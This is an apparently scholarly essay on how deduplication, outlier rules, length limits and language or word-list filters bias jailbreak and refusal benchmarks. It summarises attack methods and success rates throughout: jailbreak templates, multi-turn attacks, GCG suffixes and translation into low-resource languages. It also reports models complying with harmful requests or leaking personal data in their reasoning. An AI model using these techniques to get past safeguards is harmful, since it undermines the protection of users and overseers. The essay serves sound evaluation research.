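A minimal pair is two prompts with a small difference in wording that reverses the right response. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe contrasts. Each contrast is a safe prompt edited as little as possible, for example by changing "kill a Python process" to "kill a person".

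XSTest includes unsafe prompts because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe ones. Mistral 7B, tested in 2023 without added safety instructions, came close to doing this. It fully refused only two of the 250 safe prompts, while Llama 2 with its original instructions refused 38% of them. But Mistral also complied with even the most unsafe requests. If a filter had deleted the unsafe half of each pair, Mistral would have looked like the best model in the test.

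Beyer and colleagues list XSTest and AdvBench as datasets with highly repetitive prompts. That is a reasonable complaint if a dataset is meant to resemble real use. In a set of minimal pairs, though, the repetition is deliberate, because it leaves only one difference that could explain a change in the model's response. Röttger and Kirk's team avoided needless repetition when they wrote XSTest's prompts, for example by never testing the same double meaning twice.

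OpenSafeIntent is a more recent test of this kind. It has 115 sets of prompts, and each set presents one task with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious purpose. Uppaal and colleagues removed near-duplicates before adding four paraphrases of each ambiguous prompt, so the filter could not delete the paraphrases. They report both the share of safe responses and the share of sets in which a model was safe on all three versions. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar shares of safe responses, but GPT-5.4 was safe on more whole sets. A model with 80% safe responses could be safe on anywhere from 40% to 80% of whole sets, depending on whether its failures are spread across many sets or concentrated in a few. An evaluator who kept only one prompt from each set could not calculate the share of whole sets on which a model was safe.

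*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) builds a dataset out of near-duplicates. Its roughly 10,000 prompts form clusters of paraphrases, designed to find harmless requests that a model accepts in one wording and refuses in another. A standard deduplication filter would remove most of the paraphrases needed to find these requests.

### Attacks that work in only some versions

Red-teamers often try many versions of a jailbreak because most fail. An evaluator who keeps only one version needs to know which one would have worked, and results from another model don't reliably predict this, even when the two models are closely related.

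In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested 150 small models. They started with 75 base models, three for each of 25 collections of training text. Each set of three differed only in the random seed used in pretraining, which sets a model's starting values and the order of the text. They then safety-trained two copies of each base model on the same examples in different orders. The test prompts included 1,212 that each put one of 300 harmful requests into one of 91 jailbreak templates.

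The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs on the same text. Matching the single best of 91 templates is a demanding standard, however. When Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model, those prompts broke a model from another run about 93% as often. So a subset chosen on one model remains mostly effective on a similar one, but it may lack the version that works best. All of these models had a billion parameters or fewer, and larger ones could be more consistent.

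Word-overlap filters can delete unrelated requests as duplicates when they share a long template. Suppose a template contains 300 distinct words and each request adds ten of its own. Two unrelated requests in that template would have a Jaccard similarity of 300/320, or 0.94, and the filter would delete one of them. If all 91 templates were that long, the filter could reduce the 1,212 prompts to 91 and lose at least 209 of the 300 requests. Chang and colleagues found that particular combinations of template and request mattered beyond the average strength of each, so the remaining results would not fully replace the lost ones.

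### Frequency in real use

Some evaluations estimate how often a model misbehaves in practice, and removing even exact copies of a prompt can distort that estimate. Suppose 300 of 10,000 real messages are copies of one jailbreak that someone posted online, and the jailbreak works every time. If the other 9,700 messages are all different and cause no failures, the model fails on 3% of messages. After exact deduplication, it fails on one of 9,701, or about 0.01%. Deleting copies of harmless greetings would instead make failures look more common than they are.

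Researchers can remove duplicates and still record how often each one appeared. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) extracted 105,438 uses of jailbreak tactics from real chat logs and grouped those with an embedding similarity of at least 0.75, which left 5,688 clusters. It recorded how common each cluster was and drew on the 500 most common to write new test prompts.

### Which copy to keep

A filter that finds a cluster of near-duplicate prompts also needs a rule for which one to keep, and that rule can matter more than the similarity threshold. Programs often keep the first prompt in the file, but some keep the shortest, the longest or a random one.

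A hypothetical dataset contains 100 harmful requests. Ninety of them appear twice, first as a plain request and then in a longer, reworded version. The other ten appear in 40 versions each, which brings the total to 580 prompts. The target model refuses every plain request and all 400 versions of the ten repeated requests, but it answers the reworded version of 18 of the other 90.

| Treatment of the 100 clusters | Attack success rate |
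|---|---|
| Count all 580 prompts equally | 3.1% |
| Keep the first or the shortest | 0% |
| Keep the longest | 18% |
| Keep one at random | 9% on average, usually between 5% and 13% |
| Keep all, and give each cluster equal weight | 9% |
| Keep all, and count the worst result in each cluster | 18% |

Keeping the first or the shortest prompt removes every failure, because a jailbreak usually adds text to a plain request. Keeping a random prompt corrects the overweighting of the ten repeated requests, and on average it gives the same answer as weighting by cluster. But weighting uses all the results and so has less noise. If *K* is the number of clusters, *m*ₖ the number of prompts in cluster *k*, and *Y*ₖᵢ is 1 when the model fails prompt *i* of that cluster, the last two rows of the table are

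$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{m_k}\sum_{i=1}^{m_k}Y_{ki}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_i Y_{ki}$$

The weighted rate is better for measuring how a model handles a typical version of each request, and the worst result is better for judging whether a persistent attacker could get an answer. Neither estimates frequency in use, which requires the original counts. The main drawback of keeping every prompt is the added computation, a real obstacle for attacks that need as much of it as GCG.

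Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, show how much the selection rule can matter with real models. Their method, JBDistill, generates a large pool of jailbreaks for the 200 standard HarmBench requests and selects 500 of them as a benchmark. Since the researchers know which request each jailbreak came from, they can group the prompts without a similarity threshold. They tried several selection rules on the same pool and ran the results on ten models:

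| Rule for choosing 500 prompts | Average attack success rate | Requests represented | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 53.1% | 95% | 66.7% |
| Most successful on four development models | 81.8% | 77.5% | 66.9% |
| Most successful for each request in turn | 73.3% | 100% | 85.4% |

Choosing the most successful prompts overall raised the attack success rate by almost 29 points, but it left 45 requests out of the benchmark and found failures on hardly any more requests than a random choice did. Choosing the most successful prompts for each request gave a lower rate but found failures on many more requests. Both rules are designed to favour prompts that work, so the rates are higher than a neutral sample would give.

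The WildTeaming team looked for duplicates after the run instead. They gave each attack method 30 tries at a request and measured how often it found one success, two distinct successes and so on up to five. Attacks counted as distinct only if their embedding similarity was below 0.75. Against the model Vicuna 7B, the WildTeaming method had an ordinary attack success rate of 93.1%, and the older AutoDAN method had 89.3%. Averaged over one to five distinct successes, the rates were 88.1% for WildTeaming and 19.4% for AutoDAN, because AutoDAN almost never found a second attack that differed from its first. Since this filter compares only attacks that have already succeeded, it may count two of the model's failures as one, but the results still show that the model failed.

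Emmerson and colleagues kept all the variants in their test of 18 models. They ran each item in four rewordings and a longer simulated scenario, then calculated safety scores from both the average and the worst result per item. Scores based on the worst result were 14 to 37 points lower than those based on the average, and the order of the models could change too. Some of that difference may come from flawed variants, since a human rater judged that only 83% of a sample of rewritten items still tested the original harm.

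The worst result also depends on the number of variants and on grading errors. A model with an independent 10% chance of failing each variant will fail at least one of five 41% of the time, so a comparison between models is fair only if both are tested on the same variants. And if a grader wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail almost 10% of five-prompt clusters.

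## Length limits and outlier removal

Unlike duplicate filters, outlier filters remove prompts that are too different from the others. An outlier is a value far from the rest of the data, such as a prompt of 6,000 words in a dataset where most have 20. Researchers who delete outliers assume that extreme values are usually errors. That assumption makes less sense for adversarial prompts than for a thermometer that reads 900 °C in a bedroom. Attackers often write strange inputs because the ordinary ones failed.

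### Common outlier rules

One common rule removes any value more than two or three standard deviations from the mean. Another removes any value that is above the upper quartile or below the lower quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between them (the interquartile range). A percentile cut removes a fixed share of cases, such as the longest 1%, even if nothing is wrong with them.

These rules can set quite different cutoffs for the same data. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) gives the lengths of 1,000 pieces of model reasoning in tokens, the words or word fragments that language models process. The mean was 205 tokens and the standard deviation was 40. Cutting the longest 5% would remove everything over 270 tokens, while cutting everything more than three standard deviations above the mean would remove only pieces over 325. If the lengths followed a normal curve, about 0.13%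 would be over 325. But the longest 1% were over 332, so the three-standard-deviation rule would remove at least seven times as many as expected.

The effect on a failure rate can be much larger when a dataset mixes plain requests with jailbreaks. Suppose 900 plain requests average 30 words, with a standard deviation of 10, and 100 jailbreaks average 400 words, with a standard deviation of 50. The target model fails on 1% of the plain requests and 30% of the jailbreaks, and length doesn't affect the failure rate within either group.

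| Rule | Longest prompt kept | Jailbreaks removed | Published failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | No limit | 0 | 3.9% |
| Three standard deviations | 405 words | About 46 | 2.6% |
| Longest 5% | 400 words | 50 | 2.5% |
| Interquartile range | 63 words | 100 | 1.0% |

The standard deviation rule keeps about half of the jailbreaks only because there are enough of them to increase the standard deviation. If just 20 of the 1,000 prompts were jailbreaks, the cut-off would fall to 197 words and the rule would remove them all. The rule is therefore most likely to remove every example of an attack that is rare in the dataset.

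Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Scrambled text scores high, which makes perplexity useful for finding corrupted files. Texts in languages that the scoring model rarely saw in training can also score high, and so can some attacks. GCG, for example, searches for added text that makes a compliant answer more probable, and nothing in its basic search rewards readable text.

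Some developers use a filter to block high-perplexity inputs to their products. Evaluators testing such a product should include these inputs and record which ones the filter blocks. If evaluators delete them when testing a model that has no filter, they score the model as if it had one.

Cleaning can also remove prompts with extreme results. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generate new safety prompts and test them on a small panel of models. New runs of their pipeline discard prompts that every panel model handles correctly or every panel model fails. If a share *p* of models succeed on a prompt, its value for separating them is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when all succeed or all fail. Discarding these prompts is sensible for a test that ranks models, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they fail, because a prompt that every model fails might be the most important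 one in the set. The final selection partly offsets this by also favouring difficult prompts.

### The Antarctic ozone readings

The best-known warning against deleting outliers concerns the hole in the ozone layer. In the popular story, NASA's satellite measured very low ozone over Antarctica, but its software threw out the readings as errors, so British scientists using a ground instrument discovered the hole first. The statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim kept hearing this story from colleagues who could not support it. He asked NASA about it and published the reply in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990).

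Richard McPeters, the head of NASA's ozone processing team, replied that the software never simply threw data out. It flagged readings under 180 Dobson units, a measure of the ozone overhead, as possible errors. Nobody had reported a reliable reading that low before 1983, so the threshold seemed reasonable. When the team processed the October 1983 data in mid-1984, it noticed a sudden increase in flags. It checked the readings against the only ground station whose data it had, at the South Pole, which was reporting a normal 300 units. But the station's readings were wrong because its staff had measured at the wrong wavelengths.

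That error delayed the team for months. The team submitted a summary of the low readings in late 1984 for a conference the following August, but the British group published in *Nature* in May 1985.

The popular story is partly right. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software relied on 21 standard ozone profiles, with totals between 200 and 650 units, and could not reliably process readings far outside that range. This led to a "large rejection of data" over Antarctica until the team extended the profiles downwards. The low readings were missing from the normal results for a time, although NASA still had them.

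Joseph Farman, who led the British group, was more critical. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment on the climate blog RealClimate, he said that NASA had been flagging about 70% of the October data and hadn't told anyone how much. The summary submitted in 1984 suggests that the NASA team noticed before the British paper appeared, but Farman may still be right that NASA communicated poorly.

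The team recovered because it had kept the readings and counted the flags. Evaluators who delete strange prompts before running them have no results to go back to, and if they don't count the deletions, nobody will notice a sudden increase.

### Choosing the rule before or after the results

In the jailbreak example, an evaluator who chooses an outlier rule after seeing the results can publish a failure rate of 3.9%, 2.6%, 2.5% or 1.0% and give a respectable reason for each. Even an honest evaluator can do this, because people naturally look for something wrong with a prompt that produced a surprising failure and rarely inspect the ones that went as expected.

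Choosing the rule beforehand prevents this kind of selection, but it doesn't make the rule harmless. The interquartile rule removes all 100 jailbreaks no matter when the evaluator chose it.

A safer rule removes only values that cannot be valid. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate more than 100,000 words on qualities such as how exciting or concrete they were. They defined an outlier as a number outside the rating scale, such as 11 on a scale from 1 to 9, so they kept a rating of 9 however unusual it was. Invalid and outlying responses combined made up less than 3% of the data for each quality and less than 0.5% on average. Before excluding a response, they asked the model again, and they reworded the prompt if the model had refused. That is reasonable for word ratings, but in a test of harmful requests it would discard a refusal, which is the safe result,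 and try again to get an unsafe one.

Some faults become visible only after the run. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) leaves one attack out of its quantitative analysis because of a limitation found in the evaluator, and therefore gives no results for the category "content framing and deception". Because the paper discloses the omission and the reason for it, readers know what kind of attack is missing, though they can't tell whether including it would have raised or lowered the average.

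### Limits on the prompt

Length limits work like outlier rules, except that evaluators often choose the cut-off for convenience. The limits can apply to the prompt, the target model's output, the text given to the grader, and the number of turns or time in a longer run. When a case exceeds a limit, evaluators can delete it, cut it short and score what remains, or count it as safe.

Evaluators usually delete prompts that are too long. Li and colleagues did this in *Chain of Risk*, where they call such prompts "length outliers". They also ran a robustness check on prompts from four other sources, including a collection of jailbreaks, but applied the same filters. The check could not reveal a weakness to very long prompts because neither the original prompts nor the additional ones included any.

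Such a weakness is plausible because some attacks only work with long inputs, and many others add text to a short request. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, one of the two most successful kinds of attack used role-play and templates. The other, "wrappers and schemas", put the request inside a structured text. The results don't show whether the longer examples worked better, so we can't use them to estimate how much a length filter would change the score.

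Truncating a long prompt may be worse than deleting it. If the harmful request comes at the end, the model receives only the harmless beginning, and the evaluator records a safe response to a request the model never saw. Counting an overlong prompt as safe is accurate only if the real product would reject it too.

A length limit can also apply before any prompt exists. Deniz and colleagues told the model that wrote their safety prompts to use one to three sentences and fewer than 500 characters, reasoning that real users type "concise requests, not essays". Nobody deleted prompts under this rule, so there is no count of missing ones. They also asked for direct requests without role-play, but the pipeline later altered some prompts, and a few in the finished test have fictional framing.

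The short prompts were not necessarily easy. On the final set of 1,768 prompts, the share of safe responses ranged from 51.7% for Llama 3.3 70B to 99.4% for the larger GPT-OSS model. The paper has no matching set of long prompts, so it cannot show whether the length limit made the models look safer. Its results are better evidence about short prompts than about attacks in general.

### Limits on the target model's output

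Evaluators normally limit how many tokens a model can write in each response. A refusal often takes two sentences, while detailed instructions can take several pages, so the responses that reach the limit may include a large share of the harmful ones.

Suppose a model answers 200 harmful requests and 40 of its responses reach the length limit. Sixteen of the 160 complete responses are unsafe. Six of the 40 truncated responses are already unsafe at the cutoff, and ten more would have become unsafe if the model had continued.

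| Treatment of the 40 unfinished responses | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
| Delete them | 10% |
| Score the text written so far | 11% |
| Count them as safe | 8% |
| Let the model finish them | 16% |

The effect of a length limit also depends on the grading method. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) found that changing the number of generated tokens could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Earlier papers had used different limits, so their results were not comparable. Many of them graded by substring matching, which searches a response for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as successful if it finds none. With this method, a short limit can make a model look less safe by cutting off a refusal that comes late in the response.

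Mazeika and colleagues fixed the limit at 512 tokens and trained a model to do the grading instead. Phrase matching can mislead even without a length limit. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that sent the same requests repeatedly, unchanged. The apparent success rate was 100% when checking only for refusal phrases, 50% when the model Qwen3 graded the answers, and about 42% in an informal manual review.

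Even a better grader can't score text that a length limit kept the model from writing. Mazeika and colleagues reduce this problem by counting an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what was asked, so half of a malicious program counts. But some models begin with a warning. Deniz and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often wrote an ethical disclaimer and then gave the harmful content in full. It gave unsafe responses to 14.5% of their prompts, compared with 6.2% for the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, which was more likely to refuse outright. A limit that ended responses soon after the disclaimer would hide more failures by the larger model than by the smaller one, and could make the two look equally safe.

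The same token limit can also allow some models more text than others. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) compared a Brazilian Portuguese model with four others on 218 safety prompts and 184 tests of excessive refusal. The Portuguese model has a vocabulary of about 64,000 tokens, while the others have 32,000 to 49,000. A larger vocabulary usually contains longer pieces of words, so 512 tokens can hold more text.

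The team recorded the length of every response and whether the limit had cut it off. A limit of 512 tokens truncated up to 32% of responses. The team then regenerated all five models' responses with a limit of 1,024. They don't give safety scores at both limits, so we can't tell whether the truncation favoured any model. But if nearly a third of a model's responses were incomplete, the first scores could have been badly wrong, and the problem would have been easy to miss without the recorded lengths.

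### Reasoning that uses up the limit

Short length limits are a bigger problem for reasoning models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that safety training in earlier models mainly affected the first few tokens of the output, so even a short response often showed whether the model would refuse. In reasoning models, the decision depends partly on the reasoning. When the researchers held a particular piece of reasoning fixed, the model's choice between refusing and complying varied much less.

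*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) labels only final answers as refusals or compliance, using the share of four classifiers that detect a refusal. This method cannot label a run that reaches its length limit while the model is still reasoning. The evaluator can delete the run or count it as safe, but either choice could remove hard cases if the model reasons longest about difficult requests.

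Scoring the unfinished reasoning can cause the opposite error. In a privacy test by Deniz and colleagues, Qwen3.5-27B listed people's personal details in its reasoning, then replaced them with placeholders in the final answer. A program that searched the whole response for those details counted it as a leak, while a model that graded only the final answer called it safe. If a length limit had cut off the response before the final answer, only the reasoning, with the personal details in it, would have remained. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether users can see the reasoning.

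Some researchers force an answer from incomplete reasoning. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) gave models between 500 and 8,000 tokens to reason about harmful prompts, then generated a new final answer from each partial version of the reasoning. The team cut the reasoning only at the ends of sentences to avoid leaving the model with a broken sentence. This method shows what a model would do if it had to stop early, which is useful if the real product has the same limit, but not what it would have done with more time.

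Even a very short answer can need a high token limit. Kriegmair and Wulff wanted a single number from each model and allowed most models 256 tokens, but they allowed the two GPT-OSS models 4,096 because those models reason before they reply.

### Limits on the grader

A long conversation or the full record of an agent's work may also be longer than a grader can read at once. If the evaluator deletes the records that don't fit, the score leaves out the longest runs. If the evaluator instead cuts off the end of each record, the grader may miss a harmful action there. Cutting the beginning can remove the instruction that made a later action harmful.

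Splitting the record into parts keeps all the text, but the grader may miss harm that is clear only when several parts are read together. False alarms also add up if one flagged part is enough to flag the whole record. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe parts, and its errors are independent, it would flag about 18% of safe records that have 20 parts each.

A limit on the grader's output can cause failures that are harder to notice. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested reasoning models as safety monitors with very small output limits. At the smallest limit, three models returned no valid scores in 100 attempts each because they had used all their tokens on hidden reasoning. The software recorded a default score for each empty output, so the results looked complete.

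One of the models needed more tokens for harmful inputs than for simple benign ones. The harmful inputs also contained added attack text, so the comparison doesn't show whether harmfulness caused the difference. Still, a token limit tested only on simple benign inputs could fail mostly on attacks. If the default score means "safe", these failures make the target model look safer.

### Limits on turns and time

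Red-teamers often need several turns of conversation to get an unsafe response. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* used an automated attacker to collect 998 successful jailbreaks. Only 289 worked on the first turn, so a test that allowed one turn would have missed the other 709, or 71%. The jailbreaks took 3.08 turns on average and 19 at most, and those that didn't work on the first turn averaged about four. These figures cover only successes, so they don't show how many attacks failed or how many of those might have worked with more turns.

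Limits on repeated attempts have a similar effect. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two attacks. A ranking made with one set of limits may therefore not hold with another.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools over many steps, can run for hours, so evaluators stop them after a certain number of steps or amount of time. If an agent has a 0.1% chance of doing something harmful at each step, it will do so in about 5% of 50-step runs but 39% of 500-step runs. In practice the chance probably varies, since some situations that could prompt harmful behavior only arise late in a task, but the example shows why a failure rate for agents means little without the step or time limit.

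Statisticians call a run censored if it ends before the event they are waiting for. If a run reaches a 50-step limit and nothing harmful has happened, the evaluator doesn't know what would have happened later. Counting the run as safe is correct if the question is what the agent does within 50 steps, but too favourable if real users will let it continue.

In tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a computer system, evaluators often count an unfinished task as a failure, which makes the agent look less capable and therefore less dangerous. Deleting the unfinished runs could instead make the agent look more capable than it is, because those tasks were probably harder than average.

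The treatment of censored runs can change a study's conclusion. Leong measured how long a monitor took to notice a change in the inputs to four safety classifiers. The particular combination of classifier and type of change explained 18.6% of the variation in delay when the analysis used only complete cases, but only 2% to 3% when it allowed for censoring. Most of the apparent tendency for each classifier to have its own weak spots therefore depended on how the analysis treated the missing results.

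### The case for limits

No evaluation can let every model run indefinitely. Li and colleagues tested 15 models on 41,000 prompts, for a total of 615,000 responses. If the average response were 1,000 tokens longer, the models would have to write another 615 million tokens and two graders would have to read them. The money for those extra tokens might be better spent on more prompts or attacks.

Very long prompts can also be faulty. Someone may have accidentally pasted in a whole web page, or a program may have joined several conversations together. Li and colleagues wanted their length filter to exclude these malformed inputs and prompts that might make grading unreliable. Both concerns are valid, and a wrong grade can do as much damage as a missing one. But they are better reasons to inspect long prompts than to delete them all, because a carefully written jailbreak can be as long as an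 accidental paste.

A shared limit also makes results easier to compare, which is why Mazeika and colleagues set one. Some unfinished responses would never have become useful, even with a higher limit, because models sometimes repeat the same sentence until they reach the limit.

Evaluators can often keep a low limit and extend only the responses that reach it. This works best when the model always picks the most probable next token, as in HarmBench, because a longer run then begins with the same text. When the model picks tokens partly at random, a second run may give a different answer. The evaluator then has to let the model continue from where it stopped, or regenerate every response under the new limit, as Menezes and colleagues did. Regenerating only the unfinished responses would give the model a second chance to produce a short refusal on those prompts alone.

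## Language filters and word lists

A program can count the words in a prompt exactly, but it can only estimate the prompt's language. *Chain of Risk* removed non-English prompts without saying which program identified them. These programs differ in which prompts they classify as English, and all of them make mistakes.

### How a program identifies a language

Many of the tools that sort large text collections by language use a classifier called fastText. As *OpenLID-v3* (2026) explains, it works from whole words and character n-grams. The n-gram "ght" suggests English, for example, while "sch" suggests German. A typical filter has four steps:

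1. The program splits the text into words and n-grams.
2. It looks up a list of numbers for each piece, learned from texts in known languages, and adds the lists together.
3. It turns the total into a probability for each language.
4. It keeps the text if the probability of English is above a threshold.

If **h** is the total from step 2 and **w**ₖ is the set of weights for language *k*, the probability in step 3 is

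$$p(k)=\frac{\exp(\mathbf{w}_k\cdot\mathbf{h})}{\sum_j \exp(\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{h})}$$

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists the thresholds that developers used to select English web pages for training language models, which range from 0.50 for LLaMA to 0.99 for a collection called C4. The developers also used different language identification programs, so a page could easily pass one filter and fail another.

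### English that the filters remove

Short texts contain few clues to their language. In *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, Blodgett and O'Connor (2017) tested four language identifiers on 20,000 tweets, nearly all of them in English. Half of the tweets used language associated with African American neighbourhoods, and the rest used language associated with white ones. Among tweets of five words or fewer, Twitter's identifier classified 73.7% of the white-associated tweets as English, compared with 54.0% of the African American-associated tweets. The gap mostly disappeared in longer tweets, and above 15 words it reversed slightly.

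Changing the confidence threshold wouldn't fix the worst of these errors. The popular tool langid.py, for example, classified two tweets in African American English as Danish with more than 99.9% confidence. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) examined 300 tweets that language identifiers had labelled non-English and found only three clearly in another language.

These tools are old, but short texts are still difficult. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) improved accuracy on texts of six to ten characters by adding single words to the training data. Many safety prompts are only slightly longer than the shortest tweets. Among tweets of six to ten words, the four identifiers missed 0.4% to 8.5% of white-associated tweets and 1.5% to 15.4% of the others.

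Mixed-language texts also cause problems because the probabilities in step 3 add up to 1, so a sentence that is half English and half Hindi cannot score highly for both. In *DIVERS-Bench*, Ojo, Kamel and Adelani (2025) tested identifiers on mixed sentences from ten language pairs and took each tool's two most probable languages. Most tools almost never found both, and the best result for any pair was 16%, for Basque and Spanish. The tools found one of the two languages about half the time, and they favoured dominant languages such as English. An English-only filter may therefore keep one mixed prompt and delete a similar one. Mixed prompts could well be hard cases, since *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which mixed-language requests led to unsafe behaviour more often than English ones.

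Some people also write other languages in Latin letters. "Aap kaise hain" is Hindi for "how are you", and a filter that only looks for non-Latin letters would keep it as English. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were romanised this way. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, asked leading models to triage messages about maternal and newborn health in five Indian languages and Nepali. The models did up to 24 points worse on romanised messages. The study tested medical judgement rather than refusals, but its results suggest that a safety test without romanised prompts could miss some failures.

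Language filters can remove longer English texts too. Lucy and colleagues simulated a filter that removed the web pages with the lowest English scores from an identifier called CLD2. The filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages linked to Eastern Asia as pages linked to Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages did contain several languages, but others were in English and mentioned people, products or places whose names the identifier treated as foreign.

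Data cleaning may also make language identifiers seem more accurate than they are. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) built a test from 373,230 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled mostly by native speakers. They used existing identifiers to find the text, so languages that those tools failed to recognise were unlikely to be included. They also dropped lines under ten characters and lines that langid.py predicted were English. They exempted five languages from the English filter, including Irish Gaelic and Nigerian Pidgin, because langid.py mistook too much of them for English. Even on this partly filtered text, most of the eight identifiers tested did worse than on cleaner collections.

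### Word lists and the C4 collection

Word-list filters delete any text that contains a banned word. The best-documented example is C4, a collection of English web pages that Google researchers built from a 2019 crawl to train language models. Its word list was originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues rebuilt the collection with and without that list for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021).

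The list reduced the collection from 395 million pages to 365 million, or by about 8%, but it removed 21% of the text. The deleted pages were therefore about three times as long, on average, as the ones that stayed. A longer page has more chances to contain a banned word, so a word list partly filters by length.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the deleted pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter also removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. The exact percentages are uncertain because the statistical model that labelled the dialects was trained on tweets and may have confused informal writing with dialect. But labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

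A more recent study compares several filters on the same pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, read 55 technical reports on English language models and found eight ways of keeping harmful text out of training data:

- using only established sources, such as Wikipedia
- choosing pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users voted for
- removing pages that differ too much from a high-quality sample
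- removing text that a classifier labels toxic
- applying word lists and similar rules
- blocking listed websites
- involving people in the selection
- following the developer's own safety policy

They then tested seven filters on five samples of about 103,000 web pages each. To see whom the filters left out, they matched names in the text to a database of 10.8 million people and counted the mentions each filter removed. Their "post-colonial" group includes ethnic minorities in Western countries.

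| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity classifier) | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText (toxicity classifier) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check (toxicity classifier) | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
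| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

For each of the five word lists and toxicity classifiers, the group that lost the largest share of its mentions was a group of women. This is partly because the filters target sexual content, and pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions they removed. Other removals look like mistakes, since two of the five most frequent matches for the HateBase list were "married to" and "of white".

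The two similarity filters removed far more text and affected men most, but they were poor at finding harmful material. The one trained on pages linked from Reddit removed 45% of sentences and still left in 69.3% of the sentences that other filters had flagged. The toxicity classifiers also disagreed with one another. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that FastText flagged, so two evaluators who both removed toxic text could have removed mostly different sentences.

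These removal rates don't transfer directly to safety evaluations. A prompt is much shorter than a web page, so it is less likely to contain a banned word by accident, but its language is harder to identify. The studies measured whose text or names the filters removed, but not how a model would have responded to the missing text. Removing more prompts in some dialects than in others biases an attack success rate only if the target model's failure rate also differs by dialect.

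Filtering with a word list could even make a safety test harder. The models in Golchin and Wetter's tests refused most requests that used overtly alarming language, so deleting prompts with alarming words would remove many easy refusals and raise the attack success rate.

### Whether other languages are harder

Early results showed large differences between languages in how often unsafe requests succeeded. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2023 study in which translating such requests into low-resource languages, which have little training text, raised their success rate against a widely used model from under 1% to 79%. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a 2026 review, notes that the rate for high-resource languages in that study stayed below 15%.

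Recent gaps between English and other languages are smaller. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same 75 harmful prompts in English and five other languages. None of the English responses were unsafe, compared with 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. An English result of 0 out of 75 is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.8%, and the paper notes that its results can't separate the model's behaviour from errors by the translator or the grader. If the observed rates are accurate, a pool with 10% non-English prompts would have an overall unsafe rate of 0.9%, which an English-only filter would reduce to zero.

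*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that translation alone now rarely jailbreaks models. In single-turn tests, only one model gave harmful responses to more than 10% of prompts in any of the four low-resource languages. The differences between languages weren't statistically significant for any individual model, but English had the lowest rate of harmful responses for every model, as we would expect if a small gap remained.

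AI safety institutes and other public bodies in several countries ran the broadest comparison, a joint test of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Human annotators judged whether each response was safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, and every language was within about 10 to 15 points of English. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

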